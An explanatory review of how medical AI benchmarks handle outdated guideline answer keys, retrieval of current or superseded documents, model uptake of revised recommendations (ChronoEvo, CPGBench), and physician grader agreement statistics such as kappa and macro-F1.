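A test's rubric goes out of date as fast as the guidance it is based on. Hellbrecht and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of recommendations go out of date within three years. At that rate, a rubric written in 2024 from five unrelated recommendations would have about a one-in-three chance of still being fully current in 2027. If a recommendation changes and nobody revises the rubric, models will lose marks for giving the newer advice.

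Huang and colleagues found that only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, a test based on American cancer guidelines, still matched current guidance. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on up-to-date recommendations and compared its scores before and after.

| Questions | State of the answer key | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, liver cancer | Guidance unchanged | 63.1% | 82.1% |
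| MedGUIDE, lung cancer | Mostly outdated | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' own lung cancer questions | Current | 44.8% | 58.4% |

The same training raised the model's scores where the answer key was current and lowered them where it was outdated. Someone who saw only the MedGUIDE lung cancer score would conclude that the training had made the model worse.

A high score on an outdated answer key can also mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the MedGUIDE lung cancer questions, but fewer than 44% of the key's answers were still current. The model must therefore have given the outdated answer to at least two fifths of all the questions. It may have chosen the old advice over the current advice, or the options may not have included the current advice.

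Rubrics for free-text answers face the same risk, but it is harder to see. Kaul and Khurshid found that 28 of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional contradicted the relevant guideline. Some of these may be outdated, and others may be deliberate departures by the physicians who wrote them. Mutisya and colleagues proposed links to dated guidelines, which would make outdated criteria easier to find. However, *GAPS* (2025) points out that the original HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence.

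One criterion in *Health-SCORE* (2026), a set of general criteria for grading health answers, requires the response to follow "the latest clinical guidelines". This wording doesn't need updating when guidelines change, but the grader has to work out what they currently recommend. An automated grader that doesn't look them up could apply the same outdated knowledge as the model it is grading.

Epstein's test has more thorough records. Each answer has a web address, the date Epstein consulted the source, the exact sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. Software regularly downloads the source again and checks that the sentence is still there. But the answer to a question about acute rheumatic fever was still outdated, and 19 of the 28 models lost the mark because they agreed with the current guideline. Epstein corrected the answer in October 2026. Software of this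 kind can confirm that an old page still exists, but a person has to notice when a newer edition comes out elsewhere.

*From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) proposes making tests easier to revise by storing a guideline as a network of linked facts and generating multiple-choice questions from it. When the guideline changes, researchers can regenerate the questions, which they can't do with rubrics physicians wrote by hand. The drawback is a return to multiple-choice testing. *From Small to Large* (2026) recommends a "refresh cycle", in which test makers release new questions on a dated schedule and separately score those newer than a model's training cutoff. New questions test how models handle recent guidance, but test makers still need to check the old ones.

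Corrections also have to reach the people who use a test. The makers of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, have repeatedly revised its answers. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), scores Anthropic reported for Claude seem to come from the original version rather than a corrected one. Published scores should name the version of the test, because a change to the answer key can change a model's score even when the model's answers stay the same. Saving the models' answers makes corrections easier. Epstein had kept them and could regrade the closed-book answers to the rheumatic fever question without rerunning any of the 28 models.

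## Does giving the model current evidence fix outdated advice?

A chatbot can search the web before answering, or a developer can connect it to a library of medical references. Both are forms of retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt. Retrieving the current guideline would fix outdated advice if old training data were the only cause. In tests from 2026, the right document helped a lot and web search helped much less. A superseded document led to worse answers than no document.

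### A new threshold for blood pressure drugs

Bergamaschi and colleagues built 630 patient scenarios around recent changes in BMJ Best Practice, the reference they used for their other tests. They compared US articles from December 2025 with the September 2026 editions. The publisher had revised 283 topics in that time, and 140 of them contained changes that mattered for patient care. A language model listed the differences, and a second check discarded any that would not change a doctor's decision. The model then wrote scenarios in which the patient's treatment depended on one of the remaining differences.

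One scenario applies the 2025 blood pressure guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association to a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension, a reading of 130–139 over 80–89. Doctors previously added drugs to lifestyle changes if a 2013 calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, put the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 10% or more. The new guideline lowers the threshold to 7.5% and replaces the calculator with PREVENT. The man's risk is 8.4% on PREVENT and 8.1% on the old calculator, so the new guideline adds a drug to the diet and exercise changes he would have been advised to make before.

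Seven Gemini models answering from memory followed the updated recommendations 70.9% of the time on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised article raised it by 15.0 points, to about 86%. Supplying the superseded article instead lowered every model's score well below its score from memory.

The 15-point gain probably overstates how much outdated advice the article corrected. On the study's main set of scenarios, which the researchers did not select for recent changes, the same models gained an average of 9.5 points when given the right article. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any good reference.

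The web search was also basic. Each model wrote its queries in one batch, received the top two results for each, and could not search again. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that such a search can miss recent revisions or return older sources. A chatbot that opens several pages and checks their dates might do better.

### Old documents can overturn correct answers

An outdated document can make a model answer wrongly even when it would otherwise give the current advice. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, 87 of them in medicine and the rest in law, software and the rules of online platforms. Outdated documents turned 30% of correct answers from Llama models and 37% from Qwen models into wrong ones. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

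Newer models can make the same mistake. In a stress test, adding one outdated document led GPT-5.5 to give wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without the document. Models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use the evidence they are given, but they don't reliably reject outdated evidence.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates would help. They showed four models the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question from one when the advice was still in force to one when it no longer was. Changing the date had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Two smaller models improved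 less.

Old guidelines rarely include this information. A saved copy of the 2016 aspirin statement has its publication date but can't include the date it was replaced, so someone has to add that to the library's records. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, ranking search results partly by date and by signs that a newer version existed. This reduced the share of overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and it depended on accurate dates.

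### ChronoEvo and its three judgements

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Minnesota, uses a benchmark called ChronoEvo to test what models do when they have the new guidance and it is identified as new.

The researchers started from the guideline series behind TempoMed-Bench and used GPT-5 to find pairs in which one document directly revised the other. They had the full text of both versions for 379 pairs. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 changes in recommendations, then checked each one against both texts in a separate step. This left 1,709 changes from 308 pairs.

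| Type of change | Number |
|---|---|
| New recommendation added | 541 |
| Diagnosis | 177 |
| Procedure | 164 |
| Dose or schedule | 152 |
| Strength or certainty of a recommendation | 149 |
| Threshold for a decision | 116 |
| Wider group of eligible patients | 104 |
| Monitoring | 76 |
| Recommendation removed | 75 |
| Recommendation replaced | 73 |
| Narrower group of eligible patients | 65 |
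| Other | 17 |

ChronoEvo tests models under three evidence conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model sees only the clinical topic. In the prior-only condition, it also sees the old recommendation and its year. In the full-evidence condition, it sees the old recommendation, supporting passages from the new guideline, and the year of each, with instructions to update the recommendation. The main results come from the full-evidence condition, so they show the errors models make even when they don't have to remember or find the evidence.

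GPT-5 graded each answer on three separate yes-or-no questions:

- Does the answer reflect the direction or meaning of the change? If so, the model has recognised it.
- Is the advice consistent with the current recommendation? If so, it is clinically correct.
- Does the answer include every clinically important part of the change? If so, the model has fully incorporated it.

The blood pressure change from Google's study illustrates the difference. Suppose a model replies, "In stage 1 hypertension, start a drug along with lifestyle changes if ten-year risk is at least 7.5% on the Pooled Cohort Equations." This answer recognises the change, because it uses the lower threshold, but does not fully incorporate it, because it keeps the old calculator. The 57-year-old man would still get the right treatment, since his risk is above 7.5% on both calculators, but a patient whose two results fell on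 opposite sides of 7.5% would not.

Another answer might be, "The threshold is now 7.5% on PREVENT. Above it, try lifestyle changes first and add a drug if they fail." This also reflects the change and names the right calculator. But it delays a drug the man should start now, so it is clinically incorrect as well as incomplete.

### Results for 14 models

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
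|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
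| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Every model recognised far more changes than it fully incorporated. The gap was 20.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 26 and 37 points for the models with downloadable weights. Larger models usually scored higher on all three measures, but the gap did not shrink by a statistically significant amount within a model family. The two MedGemma models, which Google adapted for medicine, had gaps of about 34 and 35 points.

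GPT-5.6 Sol's score for clinical correctness (91.6%) may matter more to patients than its score for full incorporation (77.9%). Even with the relevant passages in the prompt, about one in twelve answers from the best model conflicted with current advice.

The test design may have caused some of the incomplete answers. The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, which discourages detail. Models also saw only selected passages of the new guideline, while the checking step compared the reference answer with the much longer guideline text, so the passages could have lacked details that the grading required. Either problem could explain why long recommendations were harder to incorporate fully, but long recommendations also give a model more to get wrong.

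### Which changes leave old advice behind?

The grader also recorded whether an answer wrongly kept superseded advice. The researchers analysed this error in detail for Qwen3-4B, a small model that made it in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 10.7% when a recommendation's strength or certainty had changed, 10.6% when more patients had become eligible and 9.2% when fewer had. It was 3.0% for newly added recommendations.

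These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the texts, the similarity of the old and new wording and the years between versions. The odds of keeping old advice were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength as for additions, about 3.5 times for changes in eligibility and 2.6 times for changes in procedure. The estimates are imprecise, and the range for changes in strength is 1.8 to 10.5. Additions are also an easy comparison, because a new recommendation often has no old version to keep.

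The pattern still makes sense, because a change from "should" to "may consider" leaves the drug, dose and disease unchanged. Most of the old sentence is still correct, and the model has to detect one altered phrase. The Task Force made this kind of change in its 2022 aspirin statement for people in their fifties at high risk, for whom it had recommended aspirin in 2016. An answer with the old wording, "should take aspirin", would differ from the current advice by only a word or two.

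Replacements were fully incorporated least often (41.1%) and removals most often (72.0%). But the differences in full incorporation across all 12 types could have been due to chance.

Old advice explains only a minority of the failures. Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5% of the changes, but it kept superseded advice in 5.9% of its answers and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. Together, these account for at most about a quarter of the incomplete answers. Other common faults were omitting a detail or an important condition, stating the wrong strength, and applying the advice to the wrong patients.

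This helps explain why a stronger prompt had limited effects. The researchers told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over conflicting older advice and reran all 1,709 changes.

| Qwen3-4B's answers | Standard prompt | Prompt to prioritise new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept superseded advice | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Recognised the change | 90.8% | 91.7% |
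| Fully incorporated the change | 58.5% | 59.3% |

Only the first three of the five improvements were statistically significant. The instruction made the model drop some old advice, but it couldn't help much with answers that were incomplete for other reasons. The researchers tried the prompt only on this model, so a larger one might respond differently.

An incomplete answer can still be clinically acceptable. Two physicians reviewed 300 answers and judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the change. They considered 61 of these (42%) clinically incorrect and the other 83 acceptable. Only one of the 156 answers that fully incorporated the change was clinically incorrect. The sample deliberately included extra cases of some difficult types, so 42% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Reporting only how often answers fully incorporate a change would make models look much more dangerous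 than they are, but most of the clinical errors would be hidden if a study reported only how often models recognize the change.

### Knowing a recommendation and using it

ChronoEvo specifies which recommendation the model should update, but when a patient asks a question, the model has to recognize that a recommendation applies before it can use it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* tries to measure recognition and use separately with a test called CPGBench. For each of its 32,155 recommendations, a language model wrote a conversation in which a simulated clinician gives that recommendation to a patient.

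In the detection task, the model reads the whole conversation and must identify any clinical recommendations and name the guidelines they come from. In the adherence task, the researchers cut the conversation just before the clinician gives the recommendation. The model writes the next reply, and a grader checks whether it contains the recommendation.

The eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but gave only 21.8% to 63.2% of them unprompted, with GPT-5 giving the most. Of the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within days, every model detected a larger share than it did overall but gave a smaller share unprompted. GPT-5, for example, detected 86.9% of them and gave 61.3%.

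The researchers describe the difference as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them, but the detection task is weak evidence of knowledge. The recommendation is already in the conversation, so a model can find it by reading carefully even if it has never seen the guideline. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, detected 79.4% of recommendations and GPT-5 detected 79.5%, yet their adherence was 21.8% and 63.2%. The two models probably don't know guidelines equally well. Naming the source does require knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 29.7% on that task while Llama 3 8B scored 5.3%. But someone can know a recommendation without knowing the title of the document it comes from.

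Low adherence doesn't always mean bad advice either. The grader checks for only one recommendation, but a good clinician might first ask another question or raise a different concern at the point where the conversation stops.

CPGBench also shows that a model can follow a new guideline without new knowledge. GPT-4o sometimes followed guidelines published after its release. The researchers read 20 such cases and found that some of the new guidelines repeated old recommendations, such as a yearly flu vaccine for everyone aged six months or older. Others contained advice that was already in earlier papers or that followed from ordinary tact. In one case, the grader wrongly accepted a mention of immunotherapy as a match for a specific new drug.

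### Training on contrasting answers

The alternative to retrieval is to update the model's stored knowledge through training. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested whether the format of the training questions matters, as part of the same project as their work on outdated answer keys. They created four kinds of question, each contrasting the current cancer recommendation with the alternatives that Qwen3-4B had preferred.

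Three of the formats (short answer, fill in the blank and choosing all the correct options) present one patient at a time. The fourth, extended matching, presents several similar patients with one shared list of answers. The model has to match each patient to the right recommendation, so it learns which details distinguish the cases.

The researchers tested the trained model on 1,992 real cancer cases, where it had to work out the cancer's stage under current rules. They also used HealthBench Professional to check whether the training had damaged the model's broader medical ability.

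| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Training, extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Training, short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Direct editing of the model (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |

Extended matching worked best, and it had nearly the same effect on a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Retrieval helped little with staging and lowered the broader score, perhaps because extra text easily disrupted the small model's answers. Gemini Flash Lite models in Google's study also gained little from web search, while the larger Flash models gained more. The small model's result is therefore a poor guide to how much retrieval can help a leading model.

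Training also has limits. The updated model still got more than a third of the stages wrong, and someone would have to repeat the training whenever the guidelines changed. Wu and colleagues, who built ConflictMedQA, found that retrieval and further training each helped and that combining them worked best.

### Did the model lack the guidance, miss it or misapply it?

Suppose a chatbot with web search gives the healthy 67-year-old the 2016 advice on aspirin. The model may have neither learned the 2022 statement nor found it in its search, or it may have found the statement but relied on an older page. The developer would need to fix these problems differently, but can't tell from the answer alone which one occurred.

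In its study, Google gave the same model the same questions with different amounts of help, which makes it possible to separate the causes. The results below are for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 3,200 main scenarios.

| What the model had besides the patient's details | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.1% |
| One round of web search | 83.4% |
| Articles it chose from a list of 354 titles | 88.9% |
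| The right article | 92.4% |
| Only the relevant section of the right article | 96.2% |

The 3.5-point difference between the third and fourth rows is roughly how much the score drops when the model has to find the article itself. Finding it was easy when the patient's disease was known or suspected, as in treatment questions, where the articles the model chose included the right one 97% of the time. This fell to 56% when the model had to work out the diagnosis from symptoms.

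The 3.8-point gap between the last two rows reflects how hard it is to pick out the part of an article that applies. In one scenario, a patient has back pain with weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. With only the relevant section, the model ordered the scan in most attempts. With the full article, it usually delayed the scan because it applied the article's rule for uncomplicated back pain.

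To find where a failure occurs, researchers therefore need to ask each question at least three times, once without search, once with the chatbot's normal search, and once with the current recommendation in the prompt. They also need to save the documents the search returns, including their dates and editions.

If the chatbot gives the 2016 aspirin advice from memory but the right advice when given the 2022 statement, it probably lacked the new guidance. Asking it directly what the Task Force now recommends can test this. If it answers correctly, it had the guidance but didn't use it for the patient. If the chatbot gives the wrong advice when it can search, the saved documents show whether it found the 2022 statement. If it gives the wrong advice with the statement in the prompt, it failed to apply the statement. The grader should then record whether the answer kept the old advice or left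 out part of the new, because a prompt to prioritise new evidence is more likely to help when the answer kept the old advice.

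## How far do physicians agree when they grade the same answer?

Deciding whether an answer leaves out part of a new recommendation takes judgement, and two physicians may judge differently. Most published scores depend on physicians, who either graded the answers themselves or provided grades that researchers used to check an automated grader. If physicians often disagree about the same answer, a model's score depends partly on who graded its answers. Researchers measure this disagreement with several statistics, and the same grades can show excellent agreement on one and mediocre agreement on another.

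### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two physicians read 100 replies about aspirin and mark whether each one "warns that aspirin increases the risk of serious bleeding". They both mark 70 as meeting the criterion and 10 as not meeting it. They disagree on the other 20, where each physician marks a different 10 as meeting it.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | replies with matching verdicts ÷ all replies | 80% |
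| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.375 |
| Macro-F1 | (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") ÷ 2 | 0.69 |
| Intraclass correlation | variance between replies ÷ total variance | 0.375 |

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that would happen by chance. Each physician marked 80 replies as met. If they had picked those 80 at random, they would both have said "met" for 64% of replies and "not met" for 4%, so they would have agreed on 68%. Kappa corrects for this. The physicians agreed on 80% of replies, which is 12 of the 32 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

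Macro-F1 scores each verdict separately:

> F1 for a verdict = 2 × replies where both gave it ÷ (2 × replies where both gave it + replies where they split)

This gives 140/160, or 0.875, for "met" and 20/40, or 0.5, for "not met". Macro-F1 averages the two, so the common verdict can't hide poor agreement on the rare one. Zhao and colleagues made it their main measure for this reason, because the answers they graded missed more criteria than they met. Macro-F1 is the same whichever physician counts as the reference, as *LiveMedBench* (2026) notes. But it is easy to misread, because chance agreement gives about 0.5 instead of 0. When two graders mark the same number of replies as met, macro-F1 is (1 + kappa) ÷ 2.

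The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in grades that comes from one source. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the grades in the example have a variance of 0.16. Of this, 0.10 comes from physicians disagreeing about the same reply and 0.06 from differences between replies, so the intraclass correlation for replies is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. Researchers can also calculate the share that comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Grades are more reliable when the share from replies is high and the share from physicians' strictness is low.

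### When 96% agreement is hardly better than 86%

The ChronoEvo study, *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, shows how much kappa depends on chance agreement. An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon independently judged 300 answers on the study's three questions. Both could see the old recommendation, the new evidence and the correct current recommendation. The study reports their percent agreement and kappa, and rearranging the formula for kappa gives chance agreement.

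| Question about the answer | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it recognise the change? | 96.3% | 0.683 | 0.88 |
| Was it clinically correct? | 86.0% | 0.644 | 0.61 |
| Did it fully incorporate the change? | 88.0% | 0.760 | 0.50 |

The surgeons disagreed about clinical correctness on 42 of the 300 answers and about recognition on 11, but the two kappas are close because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Nearly every answer recognised the change, so the surgeons would have agreed about recognition on about 265 answers by chance. They agreed on 289, which is 24 of the 35 agreements possible beyond chance, or about two thirds. For clinical correctness, they would have agreed on about 182 by chance and actually agreed on 258, which is 76 of the 118 possible beyond chance, also about two thirds.

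Which statistic matters more depends on how researchers use the grades. The 96.3% agreement is reassuring for estimating how often a model recognises a change, because another grader would have produced nearly the same rate. It is less reassuring for identifying which answers failed. The figures imply that at least one surgeon marked about 24 answers as failing to recognise the change, but both surgeons agreed on only about 13 of those.

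Hisada and colleagues, who adapted HealthBench for Japan, report a more extreme case. Two physicians checked whether each adapted criterion needed fixing. They agreed 93.7% of the time, but kappa was close to zero. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria, so they almost never flagged the same one. Hisada and colleagues take the high agreement as evidence that the criteria were good, not as a measure of the reviewers' reliability. The lack of overlap suggests that each reviewer missed defects the other caught, and that a third reviewer might have found more.

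Agreement statistics differ in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians, health equity experts and consumers looked for bias in medical answers. Their agreement was generally modest on Randolph's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the number of options, and generally poor on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses how often raters chose each option. Agreement also varied with the type of rater and the rubric's design.

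### How much do HealthBench's physicians disagree?

The largest study of physician agreement is Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench, which covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians applied the test's 34 validated criteria to models' replies. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one reply. Since 77% of all the judgements were "met", that rate of disagreement implies a kappa of roughly 0.37.

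Physicians disagree about as much in some areas of ordinary practice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but 48% for atypia (abnormal but noncancerous cells). In trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28.

One analysis of HealthBench verdicts fitted a statistical model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion to find where the variation comes from.

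| Source of variation in verdicts | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Few physicians are consistently harsh or lenient, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians may be strict about different things. If one is strict about bleeding warnings and relaxed about referrals, and another is the reverse, they could pass the same share of replies overall and still disagree on many of them.

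The criterion's share reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others. The criterion accounts for much less of the variation in whether two physicians disagree, between 3.6% and 6.9% depending on the method.

The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality between replies, because the model has no term for the individual reply. For example, both physicians may see that one reply warns about bleeding and another doesn't. A rough calculation can separate disagreement from differences in quality. Pairs of physicians disagree about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no verdicts the variance due to disagreement is half that rate, or 0.11. This is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the 2.4% for consistently harsh or lenient physicians, just under 60% of all variation is disagreement about particular cases. A little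 over 20% is differences between replies that physicians saw the same way.

By the same calculation, about 39% of the variation is shared by physicians grading the same case. That is close to the intraclass correlation of 0.43 that Borgohain and Mariathas cite from a study of clinicians scoring answers on numerical scales. They compare 0.43 with their own 2.4%, but 39% is the better comparison because the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in strictness.

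The data also can't show why two physicians disagree. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every disagreement is one vote against one. One physician may have misread the reply, or the question may have no settled answer. A panel of ten might split nine to one in the first case and five to five in the second.

No physician graded the same case twice, either, so some of the disagreement could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. When pathologists in one study re-read their own atypia biopsies, they repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, but that is a guess based on a different task.

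### Which cases divide physicians?

Disagreement is fairly similar across medical specialties. Physicians split on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency medicine cases. The highest rate, 31.8% for vascular surgery, comes from only 44 cases. Rates varied more than expected by chance across all 26 specialties, but no two specialties differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, so there are probably many small differences and no specialty that stands out. Physicians also disagreed about as often within their own specialty as outside it, but this is a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded.

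The type of question affects agreement more. Disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, for criteria about hedging, which concern whether a reply expresses the right amount of uncertainty. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals and highest, at 30.0%, for whether a reply sought missing information. Macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, which corresponds to kappas of about 0.14 to 0.46. A test's overall agreement is therefore weak evidence of how reliable its grades are on a single theme.

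HealthBench's physicians had separately labelled some questions by the kind of uncertainty they involve. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare disagreement in 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while true medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This is likely because physicians fill gaps with their own assumptions. If someone asks about daily aspirin without mentioning other medicines, one physician may picture a healthy person and accept a reply that doesn't mention blood thinners, while another may think of patients who take them and reject it. When the evidence is unsettled, both physicians usually know that. For a 55-year-old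 at high risk of heart disease, they can agree that a good reply presents aspirin as a choice, even if they would choose differently themselves.

The comparison doesn't prove that missing context causes the disagreement, because it doesn't adjust for differences in the criteria. Questions with missing context probably have more criteria about whether the reply asked for it, and physicians disagree most about those criteria. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. However, a separate set of labels shows the same pattern. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

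Physicians also disagree about borderline answers. Suppose they are grading whether a reply warns that aspirin can cause serious bleeding. A reply that describes bleeding in the brain clearly passes and one that never mentions bleeding clearly fails, but physicians could reasonably disagree about a reply that says aspirin "can upset the stomach and occasionally cause bleeding", because it doesn't say how serious the bleeding can be.

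In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates and on 1.9% in the group where nearly every verdict was "met". Some of this pattern is automatic, because the researchers measured quality by the physicians' own verdicts, and a one-to-one split always produces a pass rate of 50%. When the researchers excluded the case in question from the quality estimate, the link between quality and disagreement was weaker but still clear.

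### Why one study reports 76% agreement and another 95.5%

In the study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians judged each reply and agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements, with a kappa of 0.512. Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM test of harmful advice, reported 95.5% concordance among three doctors in the 2025 version of their study.

| Study | What physicians judged | What counts as agreement | Agreement |
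|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether a reply met a validated criterion | All verdicts the same | 77.5% |
| Japanese HealthBench | Whether a reply met a criterion written for its conversation | Both verdicts the same | 75.6% |
| NOHARM | How appropriate a medical action was, from 1 to 9 | All three ratings at most two points apart | 95.5% |

The two versions of HealthBench have similar percent agreement, but kappa is about 0.37 for the original and 0.512 for the Japanese one. Most of this difference comes from the share of criteria met. Physicians in the Japanese study marked about half of the criteria as met, so chance agreement was about 50%, compared with about 65% in the original. The Japanese physicians were therefore not necessarily more consistent.

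NOHARM uses a looser definition of agreement. Any three ratings between 7 and 9 count as concordant because all three doctors consider the action appropriate, even if they disagree about whether omitting it would cause mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm. Doctors who agreed that an action was appropriate and then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random would therefore reach 100% concordance, though all three would give the same rating only one time in nine.

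The 95.5% also covers only actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. It excludes actions whose benefits and harms are roughly balanced, where doctors would probably disagree most. The same study also reports a stricter figure, that 84% of the time the ratings were identical or nearly identical, such as two 8s and a 9.

NOHARM's concordance is good evidence that doctors can agree on whether to do something, because ratings of 3 and 9 would never count as concordant. It is much weaker evidence that they agree on how dangerous a mistake would be. HealthBench's criteria are yes-or-no, so they can turn a small difference of opinion that NOHARM would count as concordant into full disagreement.

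These disagreements also affect scores. In the Japanese study, scores calculated from two physicians' verdicts on the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. Much of this difference would cancel out in a model's average score over many conversations, but one physician's score for a single reply is a poor predictor of another's.

### Can better tests make physicians more consistent?

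One remedy is to include more context in each case. If missing context caused all of the extra disagreement in the labelled HealthBench cases, supplying it would lower the overall disagreement rate from about 19% to 13%. That estimate is optimistic. Also, a test that always supplies the missing facts can't measure whether a model asks for them. Researchers could instead leave the question unchanged and tell graders what to assume about the patient, or which missing fact a good reply must ask about.

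Another option is to break a broad question about quality into small yes-or-no questions, which Google Research argues for in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*. For example, "gives safe advice about aspirin" could become separate questions about bleeding, blood thinners and past ulcers. Two physicians could then agree on what the reply contains even if they weigh it differently.

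Narrow criteria can also catch errors that broad ones miss. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, using an automated grader. Of the summaries checked against the broad criterion "no factually incorrect information", 93.4% passed. But when physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of summaries made such a claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the broad check.

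HealthBench uses a yes-or-no format and its physicians still disagree on more than a fifth of cases, so the format alone isn't enough to ensure agreement. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, but differences in wording and length explained only about 1% of the variation. The yes-or-no format also requires someone to anticipate each specific error.

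HealthBench's physicians do not differ greatly in how harshly they grade, so training would help them less than it would help a group that did. Practice cases could still teach graders shared rules for borderline wording, such as whether "occasionally cause bleeding" counts as a warning, but nobody tested this on HealthBench's physicians. Any improvement may be modest, since psychiatrists diagnosing major depression had a low kappa even with structured diagnostic criteria.

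Using more graders should help more reliably. If about 39% of the variation in one physician's verdicts reflects what physicians see in common, the figure for the average of three physicians would be about 66%, assuming their disagreements are independent. Three graders cost three times as much as one, so researchers could save money by adding graders only to cases likely to cause disagreement, but these cases are hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas's best attempt, which used features such as the length of the reply, was only slightly better than guessing. Starting with two physicians and adding a third when they disagree is more practical.

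### Does adjudication remove error or hide disagreement?

Most studies settle disagreements to get one label per case. Zhao and colleagues take the majority verdict of three senior physicians. They measure each physician's performance against the other two, and a fourth physician decides when those two disagree. In ChronoEvo, the two surgeons discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus.

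In ChronoEvo, such a discussion raised the share of answers marked as clinically correct to 79.3%. The percent agreement and kappa imply that the surgeons had, on average, marked 73% or 74% as correct beforehand. To reach the higher figure, they must have settled at least 36 of their 42 disagreements in favour of "correct". The final labels don't show whether one surgeon noticed errors in the other's reading or the stricter one simply gave way.

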